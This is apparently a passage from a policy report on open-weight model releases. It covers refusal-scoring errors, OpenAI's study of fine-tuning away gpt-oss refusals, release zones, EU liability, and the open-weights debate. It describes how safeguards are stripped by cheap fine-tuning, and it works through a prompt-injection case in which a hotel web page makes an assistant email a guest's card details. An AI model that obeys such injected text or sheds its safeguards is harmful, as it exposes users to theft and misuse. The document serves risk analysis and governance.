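These comparisons are useful only if the creator scores answers the same way with the safeguards on and off. A common shortcut is to search each answer for words that usually appear in refusals. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) checked their own earlier experiments and found that this method had produced badly wrong results.

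The tests covered defences for models that read both images and text. One defence added instructions to consider whether a request involved "harmful, illegal, or unethical content" before answering, so many answers repeated words such as "harmful" and "unethical". The scoring software counted answers containing those words as refusals, even when the model had gone on to help.

The software flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions as refusals. The estimate based on a language model's reading of the answers was about 138, so the software had overcounted by a factor of roughly 55. The size of the error varied between defences, so the software's counts could not be used to compare them fairly.

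This error makes a defence look too strict on harmless questions. On harmful ones, it can make the defence look better than it is, because the software counts a harmful answer as safe if it contains certain words. Adding two prompt-based defences raised the safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set, but Nutfullin and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase was real improvement.

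A language model judge is better but not fully reliable. In one test, a judge labelled the same answers from one model twice, and the two rounds agreed on only 16% of the rare refusals. A creator should have people check a sample of the labels, especially where a few answers could change the decision.

Nutfullin and colleagues also discarded three of their seven test sets because the inputs were faulty. In one, most of the images were missing, and the software sent the model only the text without reporting an error. Creators should save exactly what each model received and returned, so that someone can check surprising results later.

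### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost no requests, without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

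They compared the altered models with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Below o3 |
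| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, as with o3 |

The biology results include a safety gap. On a set of detailed questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it outscored the human experts, who got about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

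The extra training improved the released model's hacking scores by no more than the margin of error. The model hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of problems such as poor time management or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but repeated attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

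Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but on most tests another model matched or nearly matched the unaltered version. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

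OpenAI was testing its own product, although it ran some of the tests with SecureBio. The team didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But it used fairly simple tools and limited specialist data, and a real attacker might do better. It also didn't try putting back the biology text that had been filtered out.

A more general problem with judging a model by what it adds is that a series of small steps could lead to a high level of risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. In the invented example, suppose the best model already available completes 43 tasks in the worst case. The new one adds only three, which seems acceptable, but two more releases like it would pass the limit of 50. A creator should therefore compare its model with a fixed limit as well as with the latest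 competitor.

That comparison needs repeating for each new model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, the altered gpt-oss couldn't break into even a simple simulated network without hints. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. These are different tests, but their results are a good reason not to apply the gpt-oss conclusions to newer models.

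### Three release zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI turns test results into a release decision by placing each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after people remove the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
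| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. Good refusals aren't enough to show this, so the creator needs worst-case results.

The yellow zone differs most from the usual approach to closed models, because publishing the weights removes the identity checks, filters and monitoring that could make a moderate risk tolerable. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend other forms of access, such as an API, downloads for approved users, or a period in which only vetted researchers can use the model. A model may stay under one of these arrangements permanently.

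A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome its creator decided in advance was unacceptable. If people discover the danger only after the weights are public, other parties have to help limit the damage. For example, hosts could stop serving the model and repositories could remove it.

Tse and colleagues decide where a model belongs by considering what it can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and not another. A model that finds software flaws, for instance, is less dangerous if companies can fix those flaws quickly. Tse and colleagues also recommend retesting a model after any important change to its training data, its training method, the tools it can use, or how people access it.

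The framework recommends weighing these factors together, without a formula. This is reasonable given how uncertain the evidence is, but it gives a lot of discretion to the creator, who usually wants to release the model. Two companies could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. *Beyond the Binary* proposes similar tiers and would base the decision on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". In either system, a creator would be more convincing if it published its limits before testing and let an outside group check the results.

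### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted partners, then through an API, and finally as published weights, because it worried that attackers as well as defenders could use the model's cyber abilities. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the weights in August 2026, only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

This account comes partly from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. It doesn't include the partners' findings, the model's worst-case scores or the zone Z.AI placed it in, so outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the tests affected the release.

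Staging can still be useful. Until the weights are public, the creator can decide to keep them private, and security teams can use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Staging helps most if the early stages last long enough for the teams to fix those flaws and for customers to install the updates.

The early stages don't protect the weights after publication, and Abliteration was offering its altered GLM-5.3 within about a month. If Z.AI's decision to publish had depended on the safeguards staying in place, that decision would already have lost its justification. A creator planning a staged release should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and write down before the first stage which test results would lead it to keep the weights private.

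## Assigning responsibility to creators, hosts and deployers

Z.AI controlled the release date of GLM-5.3 but not what Abliteration did with the weights a month later. Someone still has to supply and update the safety layers for each copy in use, and answer for the harm if those layers fail. Voluntary guidance divides this work among everyone who handles the model. Binding law covers much less of it, and in the EU it can leave the last company in the chain with most of the legal risk.

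### Guidance for the whole value chain

In 2023, Partnership on AI published its first guidance on releasing foundation models, written for their creators. The workshop report by Srikumar and colleagues followed in July 2024. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) describes it as guidance for people "building, hosting, adapting, and serving" AI that relies on models with available weights. That November, an expanded version of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added sections for hosts, application developers and people who fine-tune models. The guidance has separate versions for different kinds of release, such as an advanced open model or a frontier model that a company uses only inside its own products.

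Partnership on AI argues that several parties should share the work of reducing an open model's risks, because no single party controls how people develop and use it. Applied to safety layers, this principle divides the work roughly as follows.

| Party | Should supply | Should maintain | Should tell the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Refusal training, filtered training data, and any adapter or guard model made for the model | Corrected versions when someone finds a flaw | Which layers are optional, and how the model behaves without them |
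| Anyone who fine-tunes and republishes the model | Safety examples in the new training data | Safety tests for each version | Which safeguards have changed, and what the original licence says |
| Host | Filters, account checks and the creator's recommended adapter | Updates to these layers, and a way to report abuse | Which layers are on by default |
| Deployer | Limits on tools, and filters suited to the product | Tests after any change of model, host or adapter | What the product can do, and how to report a problem |

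The last column is easy to neglect. A host can't turn on an adapter it doesn't know about, and a deployer that assumes its host runs a filter has no reason to add one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but it uses some of the same words differently. A "provider" under the Act is whoever develops a model or an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. This includes both the creator of a model and a travel company that offers its own booking assistant, which is a system rather than a model. The Act reserves "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system in its work.

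The duties for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation went into training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains that the European Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, which triggers further duties.

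| Duty of the model's provider | General-purpose model | The same, under an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

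An open-weight model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and share it. The creator must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, and can't charge for the model.

The exemption also removes the duty to inform companies that build on the model, which is the duty that would help a deployer most. The assumption is that an open release already makes this information public, but a model card can leave out how the model behaves without its optional layers. Below the systemic-risk level, the rules for general-purpose models do not require a creator to supply a safety layer.

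The Code of Practice gives more detail about safeguards and is a voluntary way for creators to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, although Tse and colleagues describe these as requirements of the code. *Beyond the Binary* says that the French open-weight developer Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

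For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, releasing the model in stages and giving other parties tools to reduce the risk. A safety adapter could count as one of those tools, but it could hardly be the main safeguard for downloadable weights.

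### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested treating it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

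Few companies will reach that level. In ordinary fine-tuning, computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If a creator trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the travel company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach it. Its past conversations with customers might total 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of that.

Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to remove a model's safeguards. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications fall far below the threshold. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to attack a closed model, so the problem isn't confined to open-weight models.

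A rule about deliberately removing safeguards would be better than a lower threshold, which would impose a model provider's duties on thousands of companies that fine-tune models for harmless reasons. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could perhaps already argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, but a company reading the guidelines would have little warning of this.

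### China and the United States

China's binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Beyond the Binary* notes that they apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They govern services offered to the public in China and make whoever runs the service responsible for the content it generates. A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's weights therefore can't pass that responsibility back to the model's creator.

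The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with open weights more directly. TC260, a national standards committee, published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on creators and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute these recommendations to version 2.0 but list version 3.0 in their bibliography, so it is unclear which recommendations are new in version 3.0.

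The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 of the framework as "not a binding regulatory document". It also noted that China's internet regulator had guided the project, and that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 is also best read as guidance that creators may later have to follow.

In the United States, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models as of July 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration had introduced export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, with an exemption for published weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. California's law on frontier AI, signed later that year, covers developers based on how much computation they use and has no separate rules for open weights.

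Federal policy has otherwise consisted of advice. In a 2024 report summarised in Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights but that the government should prepare to monitor them and act if necessary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

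Even non-binding statements can change what companies do. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, suggested the government needn't ban Chinese open models. He argued that if each agency issued informal guidance that created enough uncertainty, regulated companies would avoid these models on their own. A bank's lawyers, for example, may reject a model that the bank could legally use.

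### A worked case

Suppose a creator publishes an open-weight model free of charge, along with an optional adapter that helps it resist prompt injection. A host offers the model without the adapter. The travel company fine-tunes the hosted model on past conversations and launches its booking assistant in the EU. A hidden instruction on a hotel's web page then makes the assistant email a guest's card details to a thief, who spends €2,000. The thief owes the guest the money but can't be found.

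The guest could complain to a regulator under the AI Act but would have to claim compensation under other laws. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposal for a separate directive that would have made claims over AI easier to prove.

If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the creator needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, neither of which concerns the adapter. The duties for models with systemic risk probably wouldn't help the guest either, because they concern large-scale harm rather than one stolen card number. The creator has done much of what the voluntary guidance asks if its documentation clearly warns that the model is vulnerable without the adapter.

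The AI Act has no category for a host that runs someone else's model unchanged. If the host handles guests' data for the travel company, it has to protect that data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its contract with the travel company may matter more. If the host promised protection against prompt injection, the travel company can claim that the host broke the agreement, but this is much harder if the contract doesn't cover safety layers.

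The fine-tuning was far too small to make the travel company the provider of a new model. A booking assistant also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The GDPR requires much more. The travel company decided why and how to use the guest's data, so it needed security suited to the risk. It would normally have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and it would owe the guest compensation unless it could prove that it wasn't in any way responsible. That would be difficult, because the company could have restricted the assistant to emailing the customer's own address and could have tested the model after fine-tuning.

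The guest's most direct claim is therefore against the travel company, which could try to recover the money from the host. To do so, the company would probably have to show that the adapter would have stopped the attack. Chen and colleagues' results for Meta's larger SecAlign model suggest that such an adapter prevents about 87% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise succeed against an agent, but only about half of those that an automated search tunes against the model.

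A court might accept that the adapter would probably have blocked an ordinary injected instruction, but not one that a skilled attacker had tuned against the model. The host could also argue that the company's own fine-tuning would have weakened the adapter.

Product liability wouldn't fill the gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal files, not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. Gomes's claim that the directive makes deployers of modified models liable for them is therefore too broad for this case.

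If the assistant had instead deleted the guest's family photographs, the directive might apply, and the travel company could be liable as the maker of a defective product even though the model inside it was free. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption clearly protects a hobbyist, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that gives away weights to promote its paid services.

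Most of the legal risk falls on the travel company, which may know less about the adapter than anyone else in the chain. This is defensible because the company chose what data the assistant could send and where, but it is fair only if the creator and host say what is missing. A host that leaves out a safety layer published with a model should have to say so where customers choose the model. Deployers can already ask for this disclosure in their contracts.

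The case also assumes that everyone except the thief was honest. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone deliberately modifies an open-weight model to do harm. The obvious answer is the person who does the harm, but a victim may not be able to identify them. A creator may be easy to find and able to pay damages, but holding it liable for every later modification would make almost any open release too risky.

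### Whether creators should keep control

Some people conclude that creators shouldn't publish the weights of their most capable models. The debate became heated in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower price.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published it on 24 July, and LeMagIT later counted 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after publication, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline. OpenAI's signature was notable because Ball had called open models ungovernable a week earlier.

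The case for keeping control of a model rests on the powers its creator gives up by publishing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that losing these powers makes open-weight models harder to keep safe. Toh and Jain add that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how safe altered copies are, and nobody has to test those copies before using them.

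The signatories accept that creators can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not see them fail. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month, and in June the US government had been able to cut off two Anthropic models at once.

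These examples show that control over a model can fail and that someone other than the creator can exercise that control. They don't show that publishing the same weights would have been safer, since a creator can still withdraw a hosted model.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's investigation supports this, because commercial safeguards had blocked its staff from analysing the attack. In Anthropic's response to the letter, Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

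Both sides may be right about their own examples. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, so giving defenders a capable model may reduce the total harm. No comparable fix exists for a new biological virus. A policy that treats all open weights the same way would therefore be wrong in at least one of these fields.

Opponents of restrictions also argue that they would concentrate power. The signatories want customers to be able to control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. David Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors. Both sides have commercial interests. Closed-model companies stand to benefit from restrictions, while Shepard (2026), reporting on the letter for *Fortune*, points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from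 firms like Nvidia.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all models above a capability threshold, open or closed. He also supports tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. The signatories agree that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem, but they defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrowly targeted rules.

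Mandatory testing is sensible, but giving every model the same test wouldn't be neutral. A closed model might pass because its filters work, while an open model with identical weights should fail if people can remove those filters and expose a dangerous ability. Lawmakers would have to specify which configuration to test. Testing open models under worst-case conditions would be right on safety grounds, but it would also be the kind of unequal treatment that the letter's signatories fear.

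Gomes raises a different objection, that restrictions may push people towards less visible systems. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI models need. For many of the rest, a small open-weight model running on ordinary servers is the main alternative to sending data abroad.

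The survey is weak evidence about open weights, because its questions were about breaking workplace rules on public tools. The point about access is stronger, but it mostly concerns small models, which few people want to restrict. Gomes proposes putting controls in the hardware instead, so that chips could verify how people train and run models. He acknowledges that older chips and civil liberties concerns would make this difficult.

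### Proposals for graded access

Many people in this debate accept that access can be a matter of degree. A week after the letter, the AI company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how a creator might widen access in stages. It proposes moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and acknowledges that some models may never reach the last stage.

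| Stage | Who benefits | What the creator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| API for a limited group | Defenders who can find and fix flaws early | Monitor, filter and revoke access |
| Monitored API for everyone | The public, while the creator watches for misuse | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Defenders who need to adapt the model, for example to build a guard model | The same, although misusers can do more than with an ordinary API |
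| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish corrections and advice |

Vetted researchers could study a model's internals before its public release. Thinking Machines points out that much of what people know about how easily refusals fail comes from researchers with direct access to weights. A creator that never allowed this access would learn less about the weaknesses of its safeguards.

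Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting stage because it gives customers much of the flexibility of open weights while keeping the filters on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend it, since it runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers would still depend on the provider for access, so this stage doesn't answer the objection about concentrated power.

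Thinking Machines used part of this approach for its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had four outside organisations test Inkling before release. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they were no more dangerous than open models already available to download. That result supports the release, but like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, it relies on a comparison with other models rather than with a fixed limit. The company acknowledges that it hasn't decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop one.

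Toh and Jain propose that regulators or independent safety institutes, rather than creators, decide who can access a model, using three tiers. Small models for education would have open weights. More capable models for research and business might require registration or approved downloads. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, with their use recorded and no downloads allowed.

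This scheme rates a model on its capability, its autonomy, the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, then applies the highest tier it receives on any of the four. For example, a model with mid-tier test scores would go in the top tier if it can act for long periods without supervision. This prevents a creator from using a harmless label such as "educational" to avoid scrutiny, but it would also put some useful, fairly weak agents out of reach of small firms.

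An independent body would have less reason than a creator to approve a risky release, and it could apply the same limits to every company. It would also have to vet defenders quickly, or they would face the same delays as Hugging Face. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests a compromise in which verified users might be able to download some advanced weights. A company could then use its own machines to analyse an attack, though a single approved user could leak the model.

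National regulators could enforce such tiers on companies and hosts within their reach, but not on a creator abroad who publishes the weights anyway. Amodei sees the same problem with mandatory testing, which he writes would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.
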